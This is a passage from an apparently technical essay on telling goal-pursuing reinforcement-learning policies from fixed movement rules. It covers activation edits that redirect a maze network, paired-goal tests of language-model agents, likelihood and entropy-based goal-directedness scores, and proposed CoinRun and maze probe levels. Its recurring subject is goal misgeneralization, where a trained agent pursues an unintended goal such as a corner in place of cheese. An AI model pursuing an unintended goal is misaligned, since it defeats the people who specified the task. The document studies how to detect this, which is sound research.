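This doesn't show that people have no habits, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that tests with time pressure can reveal them. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used contingency degradation, in which responding prevents a reward instead of earning it, but still didn't detect habits. An experimenter who changes a network's internal state therefore has to check that the change had the intended effect.

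### Why a frozen policy can't take the same test

A rat's behavior in a devaluation test can depend on both the apparatus in front of it and how much it currently values the food. The experimenter changes how much the rat values the food and keeps the apparatus the same. A frozen maze network without memory responds only to the current image of the maze, so it has nothing that corresponds to the rat's valuation of the food.

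If the researchers change the cheese's reward from +10 to −10 after training, the mouse will collect it exactly as before, because rewards go to the training algorithm and are not an input to the network. This wouldn't show that the mouse has a habit, since even a policy that finds the shortest path to the cheese in every possible maze would behave the same way. Training the network on the new reward could change its behavior, but it would produce a different policy from the one under test.

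A version of the test could in principle work on a policy with memory that receives its past rewards as input. The test also works on a policy that receives its goal as an input, $a = f(x, g)$, where $a$ is the action, $x$ is the situation and $g$ is the goal, because the experimenter can change $g$ and keep $x$ the same. For a small policy with no goal input, the nearest equivalent is to change the network's internal activity while keeping the input picture the same.

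### One activation out of 32,768

Mini and colleagues did this with the network trained on a five-by-five cheese region. About halfway through its 15 convolutional layers, the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, or activations, arranged like the picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers inspected these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location.

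They then chose one of these, channel 55, and set a single activation to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The later layers computed the action from the edited activity as usual. Since the full picture covers 25 by 25 maze squares, one activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide. The mouse often went to the patch that matched the edited activation instead of to the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

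To measure how well the policy could be redirected, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each target with the normalized path probability along the shortest path from the start. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

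The score is an average per step, so a small difference in it compounds over a whole path. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would take that path without a mistake in about 1.3% of runs, compared with about 2.6% at 0.695. These figures are only illustrative, because the reported averages combine easy targets with very hard ones.

The averages also include squares that the mouse would have visited anyway. It usually heads toward the top right even without cheese or an edit, so squares along that route already score highly. The researchers therefore divided each target's score after an edit by its score before the edit. On average, editing helped at every distance from the route to the top-right corner, but targets farther from the route were harder to reach. In a test that edited seven of the channels, the average score dropped from about 0.9 on the route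 to less than 0.3 at squares 25 steps away.

The score already corrects for path length, so length alone doesn't explain this drop. The edit may compete with the mouse's usual tendency to go toward the top right, and it would have to override that tendency more often when the target is distant. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they haven't found.

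Setting an activation to +5.5 by hand might put the network into a state that no real picture would produce. Another experiment avoids this by copying activations from one maze to another. The researchers replaced the activations in the 11 channels at the decision squares of 200 mazes with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the most likely action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% in a control where the activations came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place.

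The channels must carry more than the cheese's location, because otherwise the control should have changed almost nothing. The 40% is harder to judge, because even a perfect edit wouldn't always change the action. The new location may lie in the same direction from the decision square, or the mouse may prefer the corner wherever the cheese is. When the researchers copied activity from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right instead in most examples.

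The effect looks weaker when averaged over all the squares in a maze. Across 30 mazes, copying activity from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when copying from a maze with cheese in the same place. Many squares are in corridors with only one sensible move, which dilutes the average. Copying 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed the probabilities by only about 0.5% to 0.6% in either condition, so much of the cheese channels' influence in this test didn't depend on the cheese's location. The researchers suspect that this is partly because they picked channels with unusually strong effects.

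### Does the edit change a belief or a motive?

A fixed rule can also respond to an edit like this. If someone sent a current down the wire from one of the light sensors on Braitenberg's vehicle, the vehicle would turn as if toward a lamp. A mouse with the rule "step toward the cheese" would likewise step toward cheese that isn't there. Successful retargeting shows that the edited activity influences where the mouse goes, but the network could use that activity either to simply approach the target or to find a path to it.

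An average over all targets can't distinguish these possibilities. A separate score for targets whose paths begin with a step away from the imaginary cheese would be more informative, because a policy that simply moves toward the imaginary cheese should fail on them.

A commenter on the researchers' blog post asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that he used "motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place, which is the cheese's location if there is cheese. On that definition, changing where the mouse believes the cheese is also changes its motivation. Grietzer added that the channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they may do more than record a location.

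The commenter accepted that editing a belief can redirect behavior, but doubted that it would work reliably on a smarter agent with complicated plans, and Turner agreed. For the maze network, the disagreement is mostly about words, but it affects what the edits can show. Changing where a mouse believes the cheese is will redirect it if it wants cheese, but doesn't show why it wants cheese or how it gets there.

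A related edit looks more like devaluation at first. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without the cheese. They subtracted the difference, which they called the "cheese vector," from the network's activity at every step of a run. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector instead had no effect.

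Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese from the mouse rather than make the mouse stop wanting it. In two example mazes, the mouse behaved as it did when the cheese was missing, though in a third it didn't. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. An edit that reduced a general desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. This interpretation could also explain why adding the vector failed, since a mouse that already sees the cheese may gain nothing from a stronger signal. In the rat experiments, by contrast, the animals still knew what the lever produced but no longer wanted it.

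### What the top-right vector adds

These edits all affect how the mouse responds to cheese. None of them substitutes another location for the corner, so they can't show whether the corner is a location goal. A direct internal test would be to find the activity that represents the corner, change it to represent the top left, and check whether the mouse finds its way there.

Mini and colleagues changed a maze so that its open squares extended farther into the top right, then compared the network's activity on this maze with its activity on the original. Adding the difference, the "top-right vector", to the network's activity made the mouse more likely to turn toward the corner at decision squares in 100 mazes. In one maze, the mouse normally settled toward the bottom right, but with the vector added it went all the way to the top right. Vectors from one maze often worked in others. The researchers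 suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner, and that the vector increases it.

Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner, which surprised the researchers. If the vector simply represented how strongly the mouse pursues the corner, subtracting it should have weakened that tendency.

It is also somewhat unclear what the vector contains. The formula in the main text subtracts the activity for the extended maze from the activity for the original, while the appendix describes the opposite order, which fits the reported effect better. The formula also uses an original maze with cheese and an extended maze without it. If the researchers computed the vector from those mazes, adding it in the appendix's order would partly hide the cheese, which alone could send more mice toward the corner. That probably isn't the whole effect, though,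 because in their example, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined the effects of both.

Even a clean top-right vector could strengthen either a goal of reaching the top-right corner or a rule to go up and right. Telling these apart would require separate results for decision squares where the path to the corner starts with a step left or down, but Mini and colleagues combined the results for all decision squares.

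### One situation, two goals

Testing is simpler when the policy receives its goal as an input. In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models that play text-based household games, with goals such as putting a clean bowl in a cabinet. They argue that ordinary training encourages contextual habits because each situation usually comes with only one goal, so the model can learn the usual next action without using the goal. Their test design applies to any agent whose goal can be replaced.

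The test used 812 pairs of goals from games the models hadn't seen in training. Within each pair, the situation, the history and the available actions were identical, but no action made progress toward both goals. The model scored every available action under each goal, and it passed a pair only if its top choice was right both times. Choosing at random would pass 0.3% of the pairs.

Scoring the goals in pairs catches a policy that ignores them. Such a policy could be right on half of individual decisions by always choosing an action that suits one of the two goals, but it would never pass a pair. Guo and colleagues started from a model that had learned to imitate successful games. That model was right on 55.4% of individual decisions but passed only 19.5% of the pairs. It would have passed about 31% if its successes under the two goals had been independent and equally common.

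They also counted "habitual errors", in which the model chose an action that was right for the other goal. These made up more than half of the starting model's errors. This measure helps separate habit from incompetence, because a model that hadn't learned the game at all would rarely choose an action useful for the other goal.

EVOKE is also a training method. It returns to the same situation with different goals, tries out possible actions, and trains the model to rank the useful ones above the others. Another language model uses the results of the actions to judge which were useful. After this training, the model passed about 47% of the pairs, and its habitual errors fell from about 23% of decisions to 6.4%. Its success rate on complete games it hadn't seen rose from 60.4% to 91.8%.

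A better score on the pairs shows that the stated goal has more influence on the model's choices, but not that the model works out what each action will lead to. A habit can depend on the wording of the goal, such as "if the goal mentions cleaning and you are holding something, go to the sink". Such a rule could pass many pairs, even in new games, because the games share the same kinds of tasks and objects. To test for such a rule, the researchers would have to change what the usual action leads to, much as a detour changes where the usual path leads.

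The maze network has no goal input, but the cheese edits could serve as one in a similar test. To test cheese-seeking, an experimenter could keep the picture fixed and place imaginary cheese at two squares in turn, choosing squares that require different first moves. The mouse would pass only if it favored the correct move for both. A mouse that always headed for the top right might do well on individual targets, but it would fail every pair. Testing pursuit of the corner the same way would require an edit that sends the mouse to a different corner, which the top-right vector doesn't do.

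## Can a likelihood score tell an agent from a device?

An experimenter can calculate which kind of explanation better predicts runs already on record, instead of designing a new probe. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a method for this. It compares agents, described by a goal, with devices, described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs.

Langosco and colleagues include this comparison in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. To meet the definition, a policy must get low reward in the new environment, and its runs there must be, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

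The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we can describe the same system mechanically or in terms of beliefs and desires, and one description is often far more useful. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that the network only reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

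### How the score works

Neither explanation predicts anything until someone specifies which devices and which goals are possible. Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. If $x$ is what the system observed during a run and $y$ is the actions it took, the probability of those actions under the device explanation is

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),$$

where $d(y\mid x)$ is the probability that device $d$ would act this way and $w_d$ is the weight given to that device in advance. The agent explanation has the same form, with a sum over goals $u$:

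$$M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

The agent side also needs a model of how a goal turns into actions. A single wrong step would rule out a perfect optimizer, so Orseau and colleagues assume a near-greedy agent. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it takes one of the best actions for its goal, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes one of the others. If $k$ of the $A$ available actions are best, each of those has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/k$ and each of the rest has probability $\varepsilon/(A-k)$. Since nobody knows $\varepsilon$, they average over all values from 0 to 1. For a run of $T$ steps that are all among the best, this averaging contributes a factor of

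$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^T\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

The method was tested on a triangle that an experimenter steered through a small gridworld with four colored balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices were tables that map the last action and the type of cell ahead to a move, where "ahead" means in the direction of the last action.

The results are easier to read as the negative natural logarithm of each probability, measured in nats. Each extra nat makes a run about 2.72 times less probable, so the explanation with the lower score fits better. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.0 nats and the agent explanation 37.5. A triangle that turned whenever it faced a wall also came out clearly as a device, with 20.1 for the device explanation and 45.6 for the agent explanation. One that went straight to a balloon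 came out as an agent, with 18.2 for the device explanation and 11.3 for the agent explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also came out as an agent.

Another path headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. Its negative log-likelihood was 64.5 nats under the device explanation and 92.1 under an agent with a single fixed goal, so the device explanation fit better. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals during the run, the agent's figure dropped to 30.3. Whether the path is classified as a device's or an agent's therefore depends on which agents the experimenter allows.

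### Four trajectories that no network produced

Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of trajectory on a 20-by-20 grid, with Orseau running the calculation. This time every accessible square was a possible goal.

| Type | How they made the path | Agent cost | Device cost | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | shortest path to a fixed square that holds the goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
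| Goal misgeneralization | shortest path to the same square, with the goal elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | random moves, unless it meets the old route and follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | shortest path to a randomly placed goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Langosco and colleagues generated these paths from hand-written recipes, not trained networks, to imitate behaviors they had seen or could imagine. The path in the second row heads for the old location because its recipe was written that way. They did not compute the score for their CoinRun or maze networks. The table therefore shows that the formula can distinguish a shortest path from a mostly random walk, but it provides no evidence about what the networks learned.

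It's also an easy check, because none of the four recipes is a movement rule. The only non-agent in the table wanders at random for much of its run, whereas the networks clearly don't. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires a comparison that nobody made for those networks, so whether they meet it remains open. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

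### Scoring a path that the compass rule would take

On an open 20-by-20 grid, a mouse starts seven columns left of the top-right corner and six rows below it. It goes right seven times, then up six times, and reaches the corner. A mouse following the compass rule (right if free, otherwise up) would take exactly this path, and so would a mouse that is trying to reach the corner and happens to go right first.

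For the agent explanation, each of the 400 squares is the goal with probability 1/400. If the goal is the corner, right and up are equally good for the first seven steps, so the near-greedy model splits its probability between them. After that only up is best. Ignoring the other goals, which add only a few percent, the probability of the path is

$$\frac{1}{400}\times\left(\frac12\right)^7\times\frac{1}{14}=\frac{1}{716{,}800},$$

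or a cost of about 13.5 nats.

The devices of Langosco and colleagues take only the type of cell ahead as input. When the mouse starts out facing right and the cheese isn't on its path, the cell ahead is empty at 12 of the 13 steps, but the mouse goes right at seven of them and up at the other five. A table with a single entry for "empty" can't produce both moves. The best table, which goes right if the cell ahead is empty and up if it's a wall, predicts eight of the 13 moves correctly. Averaging over all the tables and over one shared error rate $\varepsilon$ gives a negative log-likelihood of 16.9 nats, only slightly better than the 18.0 nats for choosing all 13 moves at random.

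The devices of Orseau and colleagues also take their last action as input. One of them reproduces every step by going right after a right move if the way is clear, going up when it hits a wall, and continuing up after that. The path depends on three table entries, each with four possible values, so one table in 64 has all three right. With the same shared error rate, the negative log-likelihood is only about 6.7 nats.

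| What the device observes | Device cost | Agent cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell ahead | 16.9 | 13.5 | agent, by about 30 to 1 |
| Cell ahead and last action | 6.7 | 13.5 | device, by more than 800 to 1 |

The path is the same in both rows. The first verdict comes from a class of devices that excludes the compass rule, because that rule always checks the cell to the right, whichever way the mouse is facing. A score can favor only explanations that the experimenter included, so the first one couldn't favor the compass rule.

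The reversal doesn't depend on the shared error rate. Orseau and colleagues' main formula gives each context its own action probabilities. With that change, the device scores become 14.2 and 10.2 nats (lower is better), so the odds shrink to about 2 to 1 for an agent in the first case and about 26 to 1 for a device in the second. But the result also depends on the set of possible goals. If there were only four, as in their gridworld, and one of them was the corner, the agent score would fall to 8.9 nats. That is below the device's 10.2, so the test would again classify the mouse as an agent.

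Collecting more runs doesn't help. If the mouse makes this path ten times and the agent explanation has to use the same goal throughout, that explanation's penalty rises to about 59 nats. The penalty is then about 146 nats for the simpler devices, but only about 9 for the ones that take their last action as input. The extra runs therefore make the agent explanation a much stronger favorite over the simpler devices, but a much weaker candidate against the devices that use their last action.

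The agent explanation scores below the better devices mainly because of ties. When right and up are equally good, the near-greedy model gives them equal probability, so each of the 70 moves to the right lowers its log-likelihood by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. A mouse that sought the corner but always broke ties by going right would incur the same penalty and be misclassified as a device. Ordinary Procgen mazes have no loops, so these ties don't occur. They are also harder for a device that looks only one cell ahead.

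If an experimenter responds by allowing a rich enough class of devices, the score can no longer separate devices from agents. Orseau and colleagues consider a device class that contains every computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Some of these programs compute what an agent would do, so the device explanation can be longer than the agent explanation by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter for agents.

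### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a class of devices by comparing a goal with pure chance. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a utility function (a number for how good each outcome is) predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does.

To turn a utility function into predictions, they find the policy that achieves a given average utility while being as random as possible in every other respect. There is one such policy for each attainable level of success, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. A single number $\beta$ runs through them all. At $\beta=0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best actions more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best:

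$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac1A\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under test, $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted policy for utility $U$, and $A$ is the number of actions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor with cheese on its left or right, and makes one move. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$. Random guessing gets $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$, so the MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative. They mention that the second mouse could be given a negative score,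 but keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

For a policy that does nothing but press right, suppose there are four possible actions, ten moves and no walls in the way. Let the utility be the column the character has reached at the end. Pressing right every time is the only way to get the highest utility, so the "far right" goal predicts each move with certainty. The score is

$$10\ln 4\approx 13.9\text{ nats},$$

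the maximum for ten choices among four actions. A planner that wanted to be as far right as possible would get exactly the same score, since it would press the same buttons. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in general. Any policy that is uniquely optimal for a utility function gets the maximum score for it, and the formula contains nothing about how the policy selects its actions.

The same thing happens with the path to the corner. Suppose the utility is one point for being in the corner after 13 moves. There are 1,716 shortest paths, and the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over them. The compass rule therefore scores $13\ln 4-\ln 1{,}716\approx10.6$ nats, as does any other mouse that always arrives in 13 moves. MEG, unlike the near-greedy comparison, doesn't penalize a mouse for breaking ties to the right, but it doesn't detect the compass rule either.

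MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about intermediate outcomes. Suppose a policy can affect a target only through a second set of variables, and knowing those variables makes the policy's choices irrelevant to predicting the target. Then the policy is at least as goal-directed toward the second set as toward the target, if the experimenter allows any utility function over the second set. In CoinRun, while the coin is always at the end of the level, the character's position determines whether it gets the coin. Training runs must therefore provide at least as much evidence for some goal about position as for a goal about the coin, even if the policy is pursuing the coin.

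*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that a MEG score depends on the test environment. The score describes how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations where it was measured, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. The paper suggests that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones that predict well only in familiar situations, but it leaves this to future work. For example, if the corridor contained a pocket, the "far right" goal would predict steps back to the left, but the rule would keep pressing against the wall, so its score would fall below the maximum.

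### Some goal fits every rule

If the choice of goals is broad enough, any fixed rule can look like an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for every deterministic policy there is some task for which it is the single best policy. In the task they construct, a system has a chance of success at every step as long as it takes the actions that policy prescribes. Its first deviation sends it to a "doom" environment where success never occurs. For the compass rule, the task would be to follow the compass rule. They conclude that the behavior of optimal systems has no special detectable feature apart from being deterministic. This holds when policies have no limits on memory or computation. The Procgen networks sample their actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but it does cover the policy that always takes a network's most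 likely action.

The scores can still be useful despite the theorem because their designers restrict the goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed four balloons as goals, and Langosco and colleagues allowed squares. MacDermott and colleagues exclude a policy's own actions from the utility function, since otherwise every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. But "far right" is an ordinary goal about position rather than actions, and the rule "press right" still satisfies it perfectly in an open corridor.

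Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead base their measure on how many goals a policy suits. They divide the probability of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for the best policy by the probability of drawing that policy at random. In a stricter version, only a few states or moves carry any reward, which favors policies that look far ahead. To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier on small random environments with ten states and four actions. Its most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. In a maze, that feature alone would be ambiguous, because a compass mouse stuck in a pocket stays where it is, and so might a mouse that has reached the corner it was seeking.

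### Is there a fact for the score to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse moves through a grid without cheese. Every path is equally good at getting cheese that isn't there, so random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuing cheese. MEG gives every policy a score of zero in this case, which MacDermott and colleagues had listed as a desirable property. The zero seems harmless if read as a lack of evidence, but it means that a probe without cheese can only be scored against a different goal, such as reaching the corner.

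Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a maze policy's goal might be a particular square, the place where two outer walls meet, or the farthest point to the upper right, and each can give the same score in the usual mazes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that this is acceptable, because the measure at least makes explicit both the interpretation and the candidate goals it is relative to. That seems right for comparing two named explanations, which is all the dispute about corners and movement rules requires, but the experimenter still has to name the right two.

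How far more data can help depends on why the explanations are tied. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) separates two sources of uncertainty about an agent's goal $G$ after someone has observed a trajectory $\xi$ from a known starting situation:

$$H(G\mid\xi)=H(G\mid Z)+H(Z\mid\xi).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty, and $Z$ is the group of goals that lead to the same behavior in every history the agent could reach from that point. The first term is uncertainty among goals within one group, which no trajectory can reduce. The second is uncertainty about which behavior the agent follows, which further observation can reduce. If two equally likely goals lead to identical behavior, $\ln 2$ nats of uncertainty remain however long the experimenter watches. The formula is about goals, but the same reasoning applies to a goal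 and a fixed rule that choose the same actions everywhere the agent can go. Telling them apart requires changing where the agent can go, for example with a permeable wall or a new route.

An agent can also score low because it lacks ability, even if it is pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) controls for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. The score is 0 for an agent that does no better than random choice and 1 for one that does as well as it can. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score highly if it makes the best use of the measurements it has. To apply this score to the maze network, an experimenter would first have to establish how well the network can navigate when it is pursuing a goal. A score above 1 would suggest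 that the experimenter had underestimated this ability.

Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, under strong assumptions. The observer must be able to choose the environments, and the agent must see everything relevant and generalize perfectly to new ones. The agent must also be maximizing some utility function, which is what is in doubt when the alternative is a movement rule.

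## What results would separate a pursued location from a movement rule?

Before building a level, an experimenter can check whether a goal and a rule predict different behavior in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do a similar check for whether a level distinguishes two goals.

Five modified CoinRun levels are enough. They contain no coin, because touching one would end the run. Everything relevant has to fit on one screen, because the policy usually sees only part of a level.

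- Permeable end wall: the character can walk through the wall at the end and continue on open ground.
- Pocket: the character starts under a ledge with a wall to its right, and has to go back left to get out.
- Mirrored level: the end wall is on the left, and open ground lies to the right of the start.
- Start beyond the end: the character starts on open ground just to the right of the end wall.
- Wall in mid-level: a wall that looks like the end wall stands halfway along. It has a doorway that an ordinary jump can reach, and the ground behind it is visible.

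The pocket could look like this from the side, with = for the ledge, # for the inner wall and E for the end wall:

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10 11 12
4    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  E
3    .  .  =  =  =  =  =  .  .  .  .  E
2    .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  E
1    .  .  .  S  .  x  #  .  .  .  .  E
```

A character that runs right from S stops at x. The only way out is to go back to column 2, climb onto the ledge and cross the inner wall. If the ledge is too high for one jump, a crate can serve as a step. The start has to be under the ledge, because a character coming from the left might happen to jump onto it and never enter the pocket. The level should have no monsters, since even a character that runs right by rule may retreat from one.

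### What each policy should do

| Policy | Permeable end wall | Pocket | Mirrored level | Start beyond the end | Wall in mid-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the end wall | stays at the wall or comes back, because it has arrived | backs out, because no other route leads to the wall | runs left, because the wall is there | goes left, because the wall is behind it | stops, because this looks like its target |
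| Plans to get as far right as it can | goes through, because there is room farther right | backs out, because the ground beyond the pocket is farther right | runs right, because the open ground is there | runs right, because more ground lies that way | uses the doorway, because the ground behind is farther right |
| Runs right and avoids hazards | goes through, because pressing right still moves it | stays at x, because nothing there triggers a move left | runs right, because no hazard is in the way | runs right, because no hazard is in the way | uses the doorway, because it jumps whatever blocks it |
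| Repeats memorized responses to familiar scenes | reaches the wall if it knows the level, then moves erratically, because the far side is new | gets stuck or wanders, because it has no response to this scene | moves erratically, because every scene is reversed | moves erratically, because training never showed the far side | stops or wanders, because its training runs ended at such a wall |

The planner and the rightward rule behave differently only in the pocket level. In the other four levels, moving right is also the way to get as far right as possible, so adding more levels like those would not distinguish the two.

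The pocket doesn't separate the planner from the wall-seeker, though, because both have a reason to leave. Telling them apart takes a second level. For the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the permeable wall has largely settled this already, since the character went through it in all 114 runs that reached it. If those agents also backed out of pockets, the best description would be that they try to get as far right as possible. If they stayed at x, and a comparable network could get out, the movement rule would be the better description.

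Some levels test for wall-seeking better than others. A policy that seeks the end wall might not recognize it from behind or in mirror image, so it could still be seeking the wall even if the character runs right in those levels. A wall placed midway through the level shows its familiar side. It also avoids a weakness of the permeable wall, which looks solid until the character touches it.

Memorized responses are the hardest to predict. In an unfamiliar scene, a policy that relies on them might press right because that was the most common action in training, and it would then look like it was following the movement rule. Ordinary new levels separate the two, because the rule still works there. Cobbe and colleagues produced agents close to this fourth type by training them on the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became good at the first several levels but did badly when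 the levels came in random order. Running such agents through the five levels would show how memorization affects behavior in each.

A planner that heavily discounts future reward could also confuse the results, because it might not find the trip out of the pocket worthwhile. Suppose a planner earns one point per step for every column it has reached, moves one column per step, and needs two extra steps to climb onto the ledge. From x, it first loses columns and then gains up to five. The trip is worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.9. The networks trained with a factor of 0.999, so a pocket this shallow should be well worth leaving, but a much deeper one would be a less fair test.

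### Could this kind of network back out at all?

The pocket needs a capability control, since a character might stay at x only because it can't find the way out. The control is a second network with the same design and training algorithm, but trained with coins in random places. This network starts in the same pocket, with a visible coin on the ground at column 9.

The coin has to be beyond the inner wall. If the coin were to the left of the pocket, the character could leave the pocket by running straight toward it, while the original policy would have to move away from its target first.

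Langosco's and Shah's teams both trained suitable networks by varying the coin's position. The recordings in *coinrun videos* show that one of these networks still dodges obstacles.

These networks might fail the control, because a randomly placed coin rarely forces the character to move away from it first. In that case, the original policy's failure would not be evidence about its goal. The experimenter could add pockets to the control network's training levels, but success would then show only that a network of that design can learn the maneuver. Adding pockets to the original policy's training levels would invalidate the probe, because the coin at the end would reward the policy for backing out, whatever it had learned to pursue.

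A fork requires less skill because neither path involves a step left, so a policy that never learned to press left could still pass. Two paths lead right, one along the ground and one along a ledge, and a wall closes one of them farther on. The upper path is open in half of the levels and the lower path in the other half. A planner should choose the open path in both versions. A rule that responds only to nearby obstacles should make the same choice in both, so it will do well in one version and badly in the other.

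The original policy should also be tested in a version of the pocket without the inner wall. It should pass straight under the ledge. If it doesn't, the unfamiliar ledge may be what stops it in the real test.

### The same tests for the corner maze

For the maze, the main competitors are a goal at the maze's top-right corner, a goal at a fixed point in the picture, and a rule to head up and right. Three changes to mazes without cheese can separate them:

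| Policy | Loop added, usual route blocked | Maze shifted within the picture | Start in an arm to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the maze's corner | takes the detour, because it leads to the corner | goes to the corner, which moved with the maze | goes left and then up, because the corner is there |
| Seeks a fixed point in the picture | takes the detour, because it leads to the point | stops in mid-maze, because the point is now there | goes left and then up, because the point is there |
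| Heads up and right | gets stuck, because the detour starts left or down | heads for the corner, because it is still up and right | stays in the arm, because it can't go farther up or right |

The generator for Procgen's game Chaser can supply the loops, but a maze with loops may still lack a second route to the corner, because a single corridor may join two loops. A program therefore has to check that the corner is still reachable after the new wall is added. It should keep only mazes where the wall changes the best first step from right or up to left or down.

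For the shift, suppose a 13-by-13 maze normally sits in the middle of the 25-by-25 picture. Moving it six squares right and six squares up puts its top-right corner in the top-right corner of the picture. The center of the maze, which the generator always leaves open, is now where that corner used to be. A mouse that stops there has a goal at a fixed point in the picture. A mouse that continues to the corner could have either a goal relative to the maze or a movement rule. The shift therefore mainly shows whether a location goal is relative to the picture or the maze, much as shifting the pool did for Hamilton's rats.

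With the arm added, the old top-right corner is no longer the rightmost part of the maze. The 13-by-13 maze stays in the middle of the picture, and the arm, five squares high, extends from its lower right side to the picture's edge. The mouse starts at the far end of the arm. If it leaves the arm and climbs to the old corner, a rule to go up and right can't explain why. If it stays, the result is ambiguous, because the arm has its own top-right corner where two outer walls meet, and a mouse that seeks that kind of corner would also stay.

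The control network, trained with cheese in many places, should complete the detour and leave the arm when there is cheese in the old corner.

### How much can ten pockets show?

Suppose that policies with a location goal escape from 80% of pockets and policies with a movement rule escape from 10%. The first figure could come from the control network. The second could come from a scripted rule that presses right but sometimes picks a random action, about as often as the trained network does. If the policy under test escapes from $k$ of $n$ pockets, the result favors the location goal by a factor of

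$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^k\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each escape multiplies the odds in favor of the location goal by 8, and each failure divides them by 4.5. Seven escapes in ten trials therefore favor the location goal by $8^7/4.5^3$, or about 23,000 to 1.

| Escapes in ten pockets | What the result favors |
|---|---|
| 1 | the rule, by about 95,000 to 1 |
| 3 | the rule, by about 73 to 1 |
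| 4 | the rule, by about 2 to 1 |
| 5 | the location goal, by about 18 to 1 |
| 7 | the location goal, by about 23,000 to 1 |

These factors multiply the experimenter's starting odds. Someone who at first thought the rule 100 times more likely than the location goal would think the location goal about 230 times more likely after seven escapes.

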